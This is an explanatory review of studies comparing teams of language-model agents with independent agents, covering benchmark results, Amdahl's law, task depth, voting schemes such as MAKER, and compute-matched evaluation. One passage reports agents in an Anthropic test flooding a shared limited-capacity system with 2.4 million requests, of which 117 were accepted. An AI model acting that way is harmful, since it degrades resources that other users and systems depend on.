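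The main test was ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games on which OpenAI compared two harnesses. Each of the 25 public games has six to ten levels, and players have to work out the rules, the goal and the controls themselves. Park and colleagues chose a model that struggles with these games, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because newer models such as GPT‑6 Astra solve them so easily that a team would add little. They ran 64 single agents, 20 teams of three and 20 teams of five on every game. A team solved a game if any member cleared all the levels. Each member played its own copy, so it could follow a teammate's notes but still had to clear each level itself.

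Teams of three solved 4.6% of games on average, compared with 1.4% for the best of three independent agents. Matching the teams would take 13 independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, compared with 2.2% for the best of five independent agents, and matching them would take 33 independent agents. All the successes of the five-agent teams came from four games.

| Game | Best of five independent agents | Team of five |
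|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 39.9% | 100% |
| LP85 | 0% | 65% |
| AR25 | 7.8% | 20% |
| SB26 | 7.8% | 15% |
| The other 21 games | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 25 | 2.2% | 8.0% |

The figure of 33 is uncertain because the estimates for AR25 and SB26 each depend on one successful run. A best@5 of 7.8% corresponds to one success in 64 trials. If single agents had solved each game twice, 21 independent agents would have been enough to match the team.

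LP85 is stronger evidence. Five agents working without talking would each need about a 19% chance of success to solve it 65% of the time. With that chance, the 64 consecutive failures observed would be almost impossible.

Communication also usually helped on games that no team finished. On average, teams of five got further than the best of five independent agents in 18 of the 25 games and less far in the other seven. The largest gain was 4.3 levels, and no loss exceeded 0.85. Teams also needed fewer moves. On the benchmark's official score, which compares an agent's moves with a human's, the average member of a five-agent team scored 8.9% and the average single agent 3.8%. The best of five independent agents scored 8.8%, about the same as the average team member.

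The harness may account for some of the gain. It made agents that got ahead wait for their teammates, who could use the waiting agents' notes in the meantime. Independent agents did not have to wait.

### Teams start slowly

By the end of the games, teams of three had written about 8 million tokens and teams of five about 24 million, nearly twice as many as the same number of independent agents. But matching a team of three would take 13 independent agents, which would use 3.8 times as many tokens as the team, and matching a team of five would take 33, which would use 4.9 times as many.

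Independent agents were ahead up to about 400,000 tokens per agent. Agents in a team use tokens from the start to read the log and choose different approaches, but they have little worth sharing until one of them makes progress.

Park and colleagues tested this by varying the move limit in LP85 and SB26. A single agent given as many moves as a team of five never solved SB26, and its success rate on LP85 peaked at 10%. When they split one agent's normal number of moves among a team of five, the team did worse than one agent with the same total and never got past the first level of LP85 or the third level of SB26. Each member evidently needs enough moves to discover something by itself before the others can benefit.

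### Packing shapes and shrinking a classifier

Park and colleagues then tried two longer tasks. The first was to write a program that packs polyominoes (shapes made of joined squares, like Tetris pieces) into as small a rectangle as possible. The score was the share of the rectangle that the pieces filled, averaged over 70 hidden cases. Agents could submit programs and see their scores, with no limit on the number of submissions.

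With three hours and Sonnet 4.6, the best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, and the best of 60 single agents scored 0.883. A team of four agents in *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had set the previous record of 0.894. With up to 72 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, the best team of four scored 0.922 and the best single agent 0.893. With Sonnet, those scores were 0.910 and 0.891. It seems odd that a smaller team did better in three hours than larger ones did in up to 72. Park and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials, since they ran only two of the long team runs with each model. They also compared only the best runs, so the scores show how well a team can do but not how well it usually does.

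In the record run, the agents built on each other's work. One agent noticed that placing every piece as low as possible leaves gaps that later pieces cannot fill. It proposed favouring positions where a piece touches many filled squares, but its program was slow, and the score hardly moved for half an hour. A second agent read the description in the log and wrote a faster version without looking at the code. It used the time saved to try every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. A third agent then counted the walls of the box as filled squares, so pieces fitted snugly into the corners.

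The second task was to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. A team of four GPT‑5.6 Sol agents got it down to 1,957 bytes in 96 hours, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160. The team was behind for about the first hour and then stayed ahead. Park and colleagues' compressed reconstruction of the best human solution takes 2,461 bytes.

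The team's final program came partly from a design that had fallen behind. One agent had a 1,993-byte version when the team's best was already down to 1,970 bytes. The agent combined its version with part of a teammate's and reached 1,959 bytes. Under best@k, which keeps only the best result, the 1,993-byte version would have been discarded. This was only one team run, so we don't know how often a team would do so well.

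### Why shared progress adds up

Suppose a task has two steps. One agent needs one hour for the first step and five for the second, while another needs four and two. Either agent working alone takes six hours. If the first agent does the first step and passes its result to the second agent, which does the second step, they take three hours in total.

Park and colleagues write this as a general rule. If *X*(*i*, *j*) is the time agent *i* needs for step *j*, then

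time for best@k = the smallest, over all agents, of the sum of *X*(*i*, *j*) over all steps

time for team@k = the sum, over all steps, of the smallest *X*(*i*, *j*) among the agents

In this model, a team is never slower than the same agents working independently, because it can use the fastest agent at each step. Suppose there are ten steps, each agent takes an hour per step on average, and discoveries come at random at a constant rate. Given five hours, a team of five finishes almost every time, while the chance that at least one of five independent agents finishes is only 15%. But if the team members copy each other so closely that the five search only as fast as two, the team's chance drops to 54%.

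The model assumes that sharing uses no resources and that agents can recognise when a step is complete. As with evolutionary search, the advantage of sharing disappears if agents can't detect progress until the end of a task. Such a task has only one step, so the two formulas are the same.

Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes close to that case. It has 89 command-line tasks, and the official tests run only after the agents have finished. A single Sonnet 4.6 agent solved 52.5% of the tasks. At least one of two independent agents solved 62.4%, and teams of two solved 60.7%. Agents could often run some tests of their own, but these might not show which of two attempts was better. In one task, the agents had to find a matrix's dominant eigenvalue (the one largest in magnitude), but the test they could use checked only that the answer was an eigenvalue.

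This result is weak evidence because Park and colleagues ran only two teams on each task. The comparison also favoured the independent agents, which submitted two results and got credit if either passed, while the team submitted only one.

Qu and colleagues provide evidence that agents build on each other's work when they can see a score. Their four agents shared notes and past attempts while trying to make a small program run faster. In 36% of attempts, an agent started from a teammate's version, and these attempts produced 66% of the new records. These figures may overstate the benefit of sharing, since agents presumably chose their teammates' best versions to build on. But the team also beat the best of four independent runs on all three tasks where Qu and colleagues compared the two.

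### Larger teams and more tasks

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested communication between agents on 12 tasks, including programming, geophysics and Lean proofs. Most of the agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model, usually for 12 hours each. Teams had an optional forum.

An average team of ten agents beat the best of ten independent agents on eight tasks. On one of these, teams filled an average of 23.2% of the gaps in a large Lean proof, compared with 12.2% for the best independent agent. Communication did not help on a task where independent agents already came close to the best known score, or on one where almost every attempt failed and agents had little to pass on. On the other two tasks that teams lost, the teams' results varied a lot from run to run.

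Both sides had the same number of agents and the same amount of time, but team members used up to 2.2 times as many tokens. The gains were also smaller with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Its teams were ahead on three of eight tasks, about level on three and slightly behind on two. One of the three leads shrank from 11% with ten agents to 2% with 100.

Teams with an orchestrator did worse than independent agents on all three tasks shown in that comparison. The orchestrator assigned the work, and the other agents could not talk to each other. They had to wait for the orchestrator, and every finding had to go through it. The goal of each task is a single solution with the highest possible score, so the orchestrator may have had few separate parts to hand out.

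Very large teams did badly too. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried them, average scores fell when the team grew from 64 to 100 agents. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Part of the reason is that agents copy their teammates. In one team of nine, six of the eight other members resubmitted a teammate's new best solution within ten minutes, and eight of the nine finished with the same score. Separate teams keep some variety, because a poor choice in one does not affect the other nine.

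They also provide ten results to choose from. If team scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* teams is roughly

*μ* + *σ* × √(2 ln *N*)

One large team can expect only the average score, *μ*, so its average has to be much higher to beat the best of many separate attempts. On a task of classifying points in a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average and a team of ten scored 79.0. The best of 100 single agents would score 81.5, and the best of ten teams 95.1. The evidence on teams of 100 is thin, because Wang and colleagues ran at most two per task. The forum's index was also too long to show in full, so each agent saw only the newest posts and those it had not read.

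Communication also does not stop a team from getting stuck. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let four agents see each other's solutions and scores. For the same money, this team was 13% ahead of four independent agents on one programming problem and slightly behind on another. As their histories grew, all the agents made smaller and smaller changes. After one team had stalled, 30 more attempts per agent improved its score by only 1.4%. When the harness instead deleted everything except the best solution and restarted the agents, the same number of attempts improved the score by 9.2% on average. Restarting cost $15, compared with $25 for continuing, but its benefit varied widely over three trials.

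### Searching for software flaws

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) compares teams and independent agents on finding security flaws in 15 open-source programs, a task with many separate discoveries to make. In the team setup, 45 agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings, and another agent decided which findings were new and valid. In the other setup, Anthropic assigned independent agents to particular parts of the code.

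With Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. The team used about four times as many tokens in total (27 million versus 6.5 million) but only about a third as many per flaw. However, the independent agents were restricted to the core code, while the team could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside the core. Within the core code, the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per flaw.

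The test therefore doesn't show that talking made the search more efficient. Independent agents equally free to look anywhere might have found many of the same flaws. The methods did complement each other, with only 12 flaws in common. The team members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of search. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. A team running on Claude Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

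### Agents that make the same choice

Copies of one model often make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents started building a game together, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another, each agent could build anything impressive, and more than half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures. The agents could have used the forum to choose different projects.

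This similarity means a team explores fewer ideas than its size suggests. It can also overload resources the agents share. When Anthropic had agents compete for a system with limited capacity, they all kept sending requests at high frequency. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often run on different models.

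Communication can reduce variety further. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) let agents read each other's complete solutions to optimisation problems. After one round, the average distance between their solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229. In the three arrangements that relied on reading complete solutions, teams of identical models still scored 0.01 to 0.05 higher than when working independently, on a scale from 0 to 1. Teams that mixed different models scored 0.02 to 0.08 lower, probably because they had more variety to lose. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o, and few runs.

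Criticism helped when a fault was easy to find and fix. When the problem was to choose items without exceeding a weight limit, teams of different models that criticised each other's answers produced a valid solution in all ten runs, compared with two out of ten for teams of identical models. Violations were much harder to spot when the problem was to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced. On that problem, the mixed teams failed every time, while the identical ones succeeded in six of ten runs.

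Ann and colleagues suggest that agents share scores, descriptions of methods and reasons for failure instead of whole solutions, though they did not test this. Agents can also talk less often. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents ask a teammate only when they need something, and a small trained network decides whether the question is worth asking. On two sets of tasks, these agents did better than independent ones and cost less to run than agents using existing methods of sharing information.

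Agents that have to edit the same files can also get in each other's way. Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. The agents proposed changes as pull requests, which take effect only once someone merges them into the shared code. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share that agents merged fell steeply as the teams grew. At 80 agents, Opus 4.6 opened 980 pull requests and closed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

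Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly by staying out of each other's files. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in this test, both worked on shared files and merged most of its changes. Instructions that assigned roles or put one agent in charge made little difference. All the games were bad, so a high merge rate shows only that the agents could combine their work.

### Facts that only one agent knows

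Communication should help most when each agent knows something the others do not. Psychologists use *hidden-profile* tasks to test whether human groups can use such knowledge. In these tasks, the facts everybody knows favour a wrong answer, and to find the right one, members have to combine facts that are each known to only one of them.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example in which four agents choose where people should go in an emergency. All four know that West City has well-stocked hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one other fact:

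- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A large fire is blocking the truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by road. An agent that relies on the shared facts would probably choose one of the other two.

Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but they often failed to share their own facts or ask what the others knew. Larger groups did worse. Human groups had the same difficulty, scoring 38.5% after discussion on three of the tasks, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

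Li and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it worked in a group. Simple discussion rules improved the results substantially, so a harness can partly correct poor group performance.

Anthropic found a large difference between its newest and older models. In its version, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on most of the Claude models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the facts known to all four agents pointed to the wrong option. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time.

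## Which problems can be divided among agents, and which cannot?

In the emergency-planning tasks, the facts were already divided among the agents. Usually an orchestrator or the agents have to divide the work, and the benefit of dividing it depends on how much can be done without waiting for the rest.

### Amdahl's law

The list of board members for one company does not depend on the list for another, so 50 agents could compile 50 lists at once. In the gem problem, an agent cannot count the emeralds until it knows the number of rubies, so a second agent would have to wait. Most tasks contain some work of each kind. If *f* is the share of a task that agents can do in parallel and *k* is the number of agents, then

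speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

The part of a project that cannot be divided limits how much extra agents can speed it up. This is Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 paper on processors by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. For example, suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, and 95 of those hours can be shared. A thousand agents would finish the shared work in about six minutes, but the rest would still take five hours. The project would be done 19.6 times as fast, and even a million agents could not make it 20 times as fast.

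| Share that can be done in parallel | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |
| *f* = 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 20 |
| *f* = 0.99 | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 100 |

The law predicts how much faster a team will finish a fixed amount of work that one agent would eventually finish alone. It doesn't predict whether a team will solve a problem that single agents fail to solve, such as the game LP85, which Park and colleagues' teams of five solved. It also assumes that coordination takes no time, so real teams should speed up less than it predicts.

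### Twenty functions and up to five agents

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents that wrote small software libraries. All members of a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

Each library had 20 functions. In the most parallel version, agents could write 18 of them in any order. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain in which each function used the one before it. One such chain went from adding two numbers to summing a list, then to the mean and the variance. In the most serial version, the chain had 16 functions. Mieczkowski and colleagues set *f* at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three versions. With those values, five agents can be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast as one.

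In the first experiment, a program assigned all the functions before the run and gave each chain to a single agent. Teams sped up most on the parallel libraries and least on the serial ones, as the law predicts. On the most parallel libraries, they were 2.19 times as fast as a single agent, significantly below the law's limit. GPT-5.2 and Gemini accounted for most of the shortfall.

On the most serial libraries, teams were on average only 1.13 times as fast as one agent but used 5.83 times as many tokens. Most of the agents soon had nothing to do, but the harness kept sending them the updated task list and they kept replying. In one Gemini run on a mixed library, 45% of the replies achieved nothing, including an idle agent's congratulations to its teammate on each finished task.

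In the second experiment, the agents chose their own functions. The median speedup across the libraries fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than one agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, or started on functions that depended on others not yet written. In one run, three Gemini agents claimed the same function in the first round, and one planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. The agents also sent more messages and spent more rounds without finishing anything.

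Choosing their own work did help the agents cope with slow teammates. When a program fixes the assignments, the whole team may have to wait for its slowest member, whereas agents that choose freely can take over unfinished work. The median wait for the slowest agent in a round was 2.64 seconds with fixed assignments and 1.42 seconds without them. This saving was too small to make up for the conflicts. The comparison probably overstates how well the self-assigned teams did, because Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that did not finish in time. They did so 91 times for self-assigned teams and never for the others.

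The program that assigned the work also had an advantage because it had information about every dependency in advance and used no tokens. An orchestrator would have to work out the dependencies itself and might get them wrong. Frontier's *Language model teams as distributed systems* (2026), a summary of the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, notes that the findings may not carry over to open-ended work.

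The best arrangement of agents depends on the task. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) gained up to 13 points on the ProgramLab test by choosing a better structure for the same ten agents. Kim and colleagues found that teams can lose accuracy as well as time on tasks that require planning in sequence.

### Total work and depth

Computer scientists distinguish the total work in a task from its *depth*, the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. With enough agents, depth determines how long the task takes. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) analysed teams in which each agent sees only its own part of a long input, and found three patterns (*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*).

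| Task | Example | What more agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find one fact in a long document. | They can cover a longer document with hardly any messages. |
| State tracking | Decide whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. | They reduce the depth but need more messages. |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Find the boss of the friend of George. | They can hold more facts, but the depth stays about the same. |

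For state tracking with *N* digits and *k* agents, the depth, or number of steps that must happen one after another, is about *N*/*k* + log *k*. For example, to find whether 1,024 binary digits contain an odd or even number of 1s, each of 32 agents checks 32 digits. The agents then combine their results in pairs over five rounds, so the depth is about 37 instead of 1,024. Multi-hop reasoning can't be divided this way because each hop depends on the answer to the previous one. To identify a friend's boss, for instance, the agents must first find out who the friend is. A question with ten such hops takes about ten rounds however many agents there are.

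Tests with Llama 3.3 70B mostly followed these predictions. But on some questions with only four hops, a simple vote beat the step-by-step lookup, perhaps because each extra round adds another chance of error.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that a team cannot reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, because a single agent could take all the members' turns in sequence. In this theory, a single agent with enough time and a long enough context can do anything a team can. Real agents have limited contexts, so a team may still do better in practice.

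In Danus's proof about matroids, 664 facts support the theorem in chains up to 54 steps long. If every fact took equally long to prove, even an unlimited number of workers could have proved those facts only about 12 times as fast as one worker (664 ÷ 54). But Danus also proved nearly 2,500 facts that the theorem did not need, and workers can work on many such facts at once.

### Many short attempts or one long one

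When a problem needs a long chain of steps, having many agents each make a short attempt and then vote can fail completely. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) proves this using a graph with two separate parts. The model is given a starting point and two targets, one in each part, and has to say which target can be reached from the start, so a random guess is right half the time.

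The theorem is about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It assumes that the network has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with limited precision. For a graph with *n* points, it says:

- One chain of reasoning can solve every such problem if its length may grow as a fixed power of *n*.
- If every chain has the same fixed maximum length, a majority vote does no better than chance as *n* grows, even if the number of independent chains grows as any fixed power of *n*.

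The proof also needs an assumption from complexity theory, which most researchers in the field accept. Circuits with a fixed number of layers, even if they can take majority votes, cannot solve every problem that a computer can solve with very little memory. (In technical terms, the class TC⁰ does not contain the class L.)

A transformer's layers limit how many sequential steps it can carry out for each token. A chain of fixed length therefore takes a fixed number of steps, and counting the votes adds only a few more. The whole vote is equivalent to a circuit with a fixed number of layers. Under the assumption, no such circuit can follow connections through graphs of every size.

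Mirtaheri and colleagues give a simpler version in which the graph is two separate paths and an agent looks up the neighbours of one point at a time. If each path has 100 links, 99 lookups are always enough. An agent limited to 49 lookups cannot see enough of the path to connect the start to a target, so it is right exactly half the time, and a vote among a thousand such agents mostly combines guesses.

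A perfect verifier helps, but the number of attempts needed may still be too large. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small networks on graphs with detours and dead ends. A network that had learned to write only the shortest route could not identify the correct turn at a junction. It succeeded only as often as a random walker, whose chance of taking the shortest route through the largest graphs was 1 in 768. It would therefore need about 768 attempts for a 63% chance of success, and four times as many for each additional section of graph. Another network, which had learned to explore and turn back at dead ends, solved these graphs with one longer chain of reasoning.

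Length has diminishing returns too. With Qwen3-32B and similar models, voting became useful only once each reasoning chain reached about a thousand tokens, but when chains were long enough, running more of them was more efficient than lengthening them further. In *L1* (2025), a test of small reasoning models, voting was almost always worse than a single longer chain with the same total number of tokens.

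These results apply to agents that do not communicate. For some problems, communication can replace a long chain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues proved that deciding by vote whether the number of 1s is odd takes exponentially many agents if each chain's length grows only like log *N*. If the agents instead combine their results in pairs, *N* agents with chains of that length are enough.

Other problems probably cannot be sped up this much even with communication. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra people help little even if the total work is the same. They call a problem *inherently serial* if its depth must grow faster than any power of log *N* when the number of processors grows only as a power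 of *N*.

Predicting the motion of colliding billiard balls is an example of a problem that probably can't be solved much faster by dividing it among agents. The balls can imitate any computer, so a general method for predicting them quickly in parallel would also speed up every computation of manageable length. No such method exists if, as is widely believed, some problems with reasonably fast solutions have no fast parallel ones.

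*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* also classifies answering mathematical questions as inherently serial, but this classification applies to a problem's hardest cases, and particular cases may be much easier to divide. It is also less informative about problems that mostly involve searching through a vast number of possibilities. For example, the proof of the cycle double cover conjecture was short but hard to find, and many agents can search for such a proof in parallel.

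### A million moves without an error

In a long chain of steps, one wrong step can spoil everything that follows. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed that using many agents can prevent this on a suitable task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle had 20 disks, so solving it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

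MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got about one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, the chance of getting every move right is 0.999^1,048,575, or about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. MAKER therefore treats every move as a separate task. Several agents each see the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and propose the next move. They keep voting until one answer is ahead by a set number of votes, *v*. If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer wins with probability

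*p*^*v* / (*p*^*v* + (1 − *p*)^*v*)

| Required lead | Chance of an error on one move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 1,000 | almost zero |
| 2 votes | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes an error about 1,000 times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves. A puzzle with a trillion moves would need a lead of five. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, which takes just over three votes per move on average, and MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error.

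Voting works this well only because the steps are so small. If an agent had to make 10,000 moves at a time, only 0.0045% of its answers would be entirely right, and the voters would hardly ever agree.

MAKER is consistent with the theory about depth. Each move starts from the position the last one left, so the run still has more than a million steps in sequence. The extra agents make this chain of steps reliable but do not shorten it.

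The agents also did not have to work out how to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues gave them the strategy, which is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Each agent only had to apply this rule once. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same, but they wanted to test whether agents can carry out a plan rather than invent one.

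Someone working on an open problem does not know the steps in advance, so they cannot assign them to different agents. A known proof, such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem, is easier to divide because its lemmas are already written down. On an open problem, a harness would also struggle to count votes on ideas, because two agents can express the same idea differently.

In an early test, Meyerson and colleagues let agents divide a task themselves and vote on how to do it. The agents correctly multiplied pairs of six-digit numbers about 95% of the time, more often than a single agent did. That is encouraging, but multiplication has a standard method for splitting it into smaller parts.

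### When voting fails on a single step

Voting selects the most common answer, so a single move that agents usually get wrong in the same way can make the whole run fail. If agents choose the right move only 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, the right move wins the vote 23% of the time when the winner needs a three-vote lead, and less than 2% of the time when it needs a ten-vote lead.

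The Tower of Hanoi mostly avoids this problem. In two test runs on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both. MAKER also discards badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, because agents tend to produce them when their reasoning has gone wrong. Even so, one move took 18 votes, because some agents read the wrong end of a list as the top of a stack.

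In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle with much harder steps. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of *n* pieces must swap places on a one-dimensional board, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. They also gave the model the strategy. With *n* = 11, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs when it voted on each move. With *n* = 12, which takes only 168 moves, its success rate fell to 16%. The model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time.

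The remedy gives the agents a little more context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model works out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before. A mistake may then lead to a contradiction that the model detects and corrects. The harness takes a vote among these longer attempts. With this method, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 56% of runs with *n* = 12 and 76% with *n* = 13. Steps can therefore be too small as well as too large, because an agent that works out only one move cannot check where it leads.

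Pushkin and Abbé found that the models they tested had trouble with largely different moves. A team that mixes models might therefore get past steps that stop many copies of one model, but Pushkin and Abbé did not test such a team.

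## Does a team beat one agent that is given the same compute?

A team usually writes far more text than a single agent, so when it does better, the extra compute may be the whole reason. Anthropic's 2025 research assistant used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to a figure cited by Kim and colleagues. Comparing a team and a single agent at equal compute rules this explanation out, but researchers first have to decide what counts as compute.

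### What to hold equal

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six resources: thinking tokens, total tokens (including the text that agents read), money, time, independent attempts, and calls to tools or verifiers. Hardly any experiment can equalise all six. For example, a team may use as many tokens as a single agent but finish sooner because its members work in parallel.

Reading is easy to overlook. Suppose three agents answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The question takes up 400 tokens and each answer 100. The first round uses 3 × 500 = 1,500 tokens. In the second, each agent also reads two answers, so the round uses 3 × 700 = 2,100. The total of 3,600 tokens would pay for 7.2 independent answers, so a fair opponent for this team is a vote among seven or eight answers, not three. In general, if *k* agents talk for *t* rounds and each reads the others'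 latest answers, their tokens would pay for

*kt* + (*t* − 1) × *k*(*k* − 1) × *r*

independent answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (0.2 here). Five agents that talk for three rounds use as much as 23 independent answers.

The budgets do not have to be exactly equal. To show that a team is better, researchers must compare it with a single agent or a vote that uses at least as much of the resource in question. If the single agent or vote does at least as well as the team, it can have a smaller budget and still show that the team is no better. Choi and colleagues found that a vote beat debate. The vote used only the answers that the agents had written before debating, so it cannot have used more compute than the debate, and the result counts against debate.

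### Six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, as single agents and in each of the four team layouts. Anthropic withdrew one model before the researchers added the last two sets, which leaves 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. Earlier versions of the study cover 180. The table shows average success rates for three of the five arrangements.

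| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web search | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

The study reports relative changes ranging from +80.8% to −70.0%. The largest gain was on financial analysis, where a centralised team raised performance from 34.9% to 63.1%. The largest loss was on crafting, where an independent team lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0%. The average change across all tasks and layouts was −0.3%. Decentralised teams did slightly better than single agents on web search (35%) and office work (66%).

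The crafting tasks show how a team can create unnecessary work. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. On financial analysis, by contrast, one agent could study the news while others read company filings or assessed operations. Kim and colleagues rated the two sets of tasks as almost equally complex (0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the difference probably comes from how easily the work can be divided.

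Independent teams were also at a disadvantage because the harness joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Their results are therefore weak evidence about how well majority voting or best@k works.

It is not entirely clear how well the study matched compute. Teams and single agents had the same total step limit, so each team member was allowed fewer steps. Kim and colleagues report that both averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but also that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's token budget. If teams did use more tokens, their losses on crafting are more convincing, but some of their gains on financial analysis may come from the extra tokens.

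### The 45% threshold

To predict when a team would help, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations. It uses the language model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the success rate of a single agent and several measures of coordination. In this model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236*s*

where *s* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at *s* = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. Above that, adding agents is expected to lower the score.

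A threshold of this kind makes sense, since a team has less room to improve on an agent that already solves most tasks. But its exact position is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the first number (−0.074 to 0.155) is alone wide enough that the threshold could be much higher or lower.

Kim and colleagues call this effect their most robust finding, but the evidence for it is weaker than that. They ran two stricter checks, one to account for the small number of task sets and one to account for testing many effects at once. The single agent's success rate passed both checks as a predictor of the team's performance, but this shows only that teams also tend to do better on tasks that single agents often solve. The term that produces the threshold failed both checks. Chance may also have contributed to the effect, because a single agent that scores high by luck makes the team look worse by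 comparison.

On the software and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set, although each success rate came from only 20 tasks and had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

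A low single-agent success rate doesn't guarantee that a team will help, either. Single agents scored below 45% on both web search and command-line tasks, yet centralised teams did no better on web search and did worse on command-line tasks.

### A weak fit and a good choice

Kim and colleagues' statistical model explained 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) on combinations they had left out when fitting it. A simpler version that used only the language model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36%, so the measures of coordination added very little.

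The full model nevertheless picked the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the combinations left out, compared with 54% for a model based only on ability and 20% expected from random choice. It can choose well despite inaccurate forecasts because it only has to rank the arrangements correctly. For example, if its forecasts were 15 points too low for every arrangement, the best one would still come first. However, the combinations left out came from the same six sets of tasks, so the 87% may not hold for new kinds of work.

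### What "17 times the errors" means

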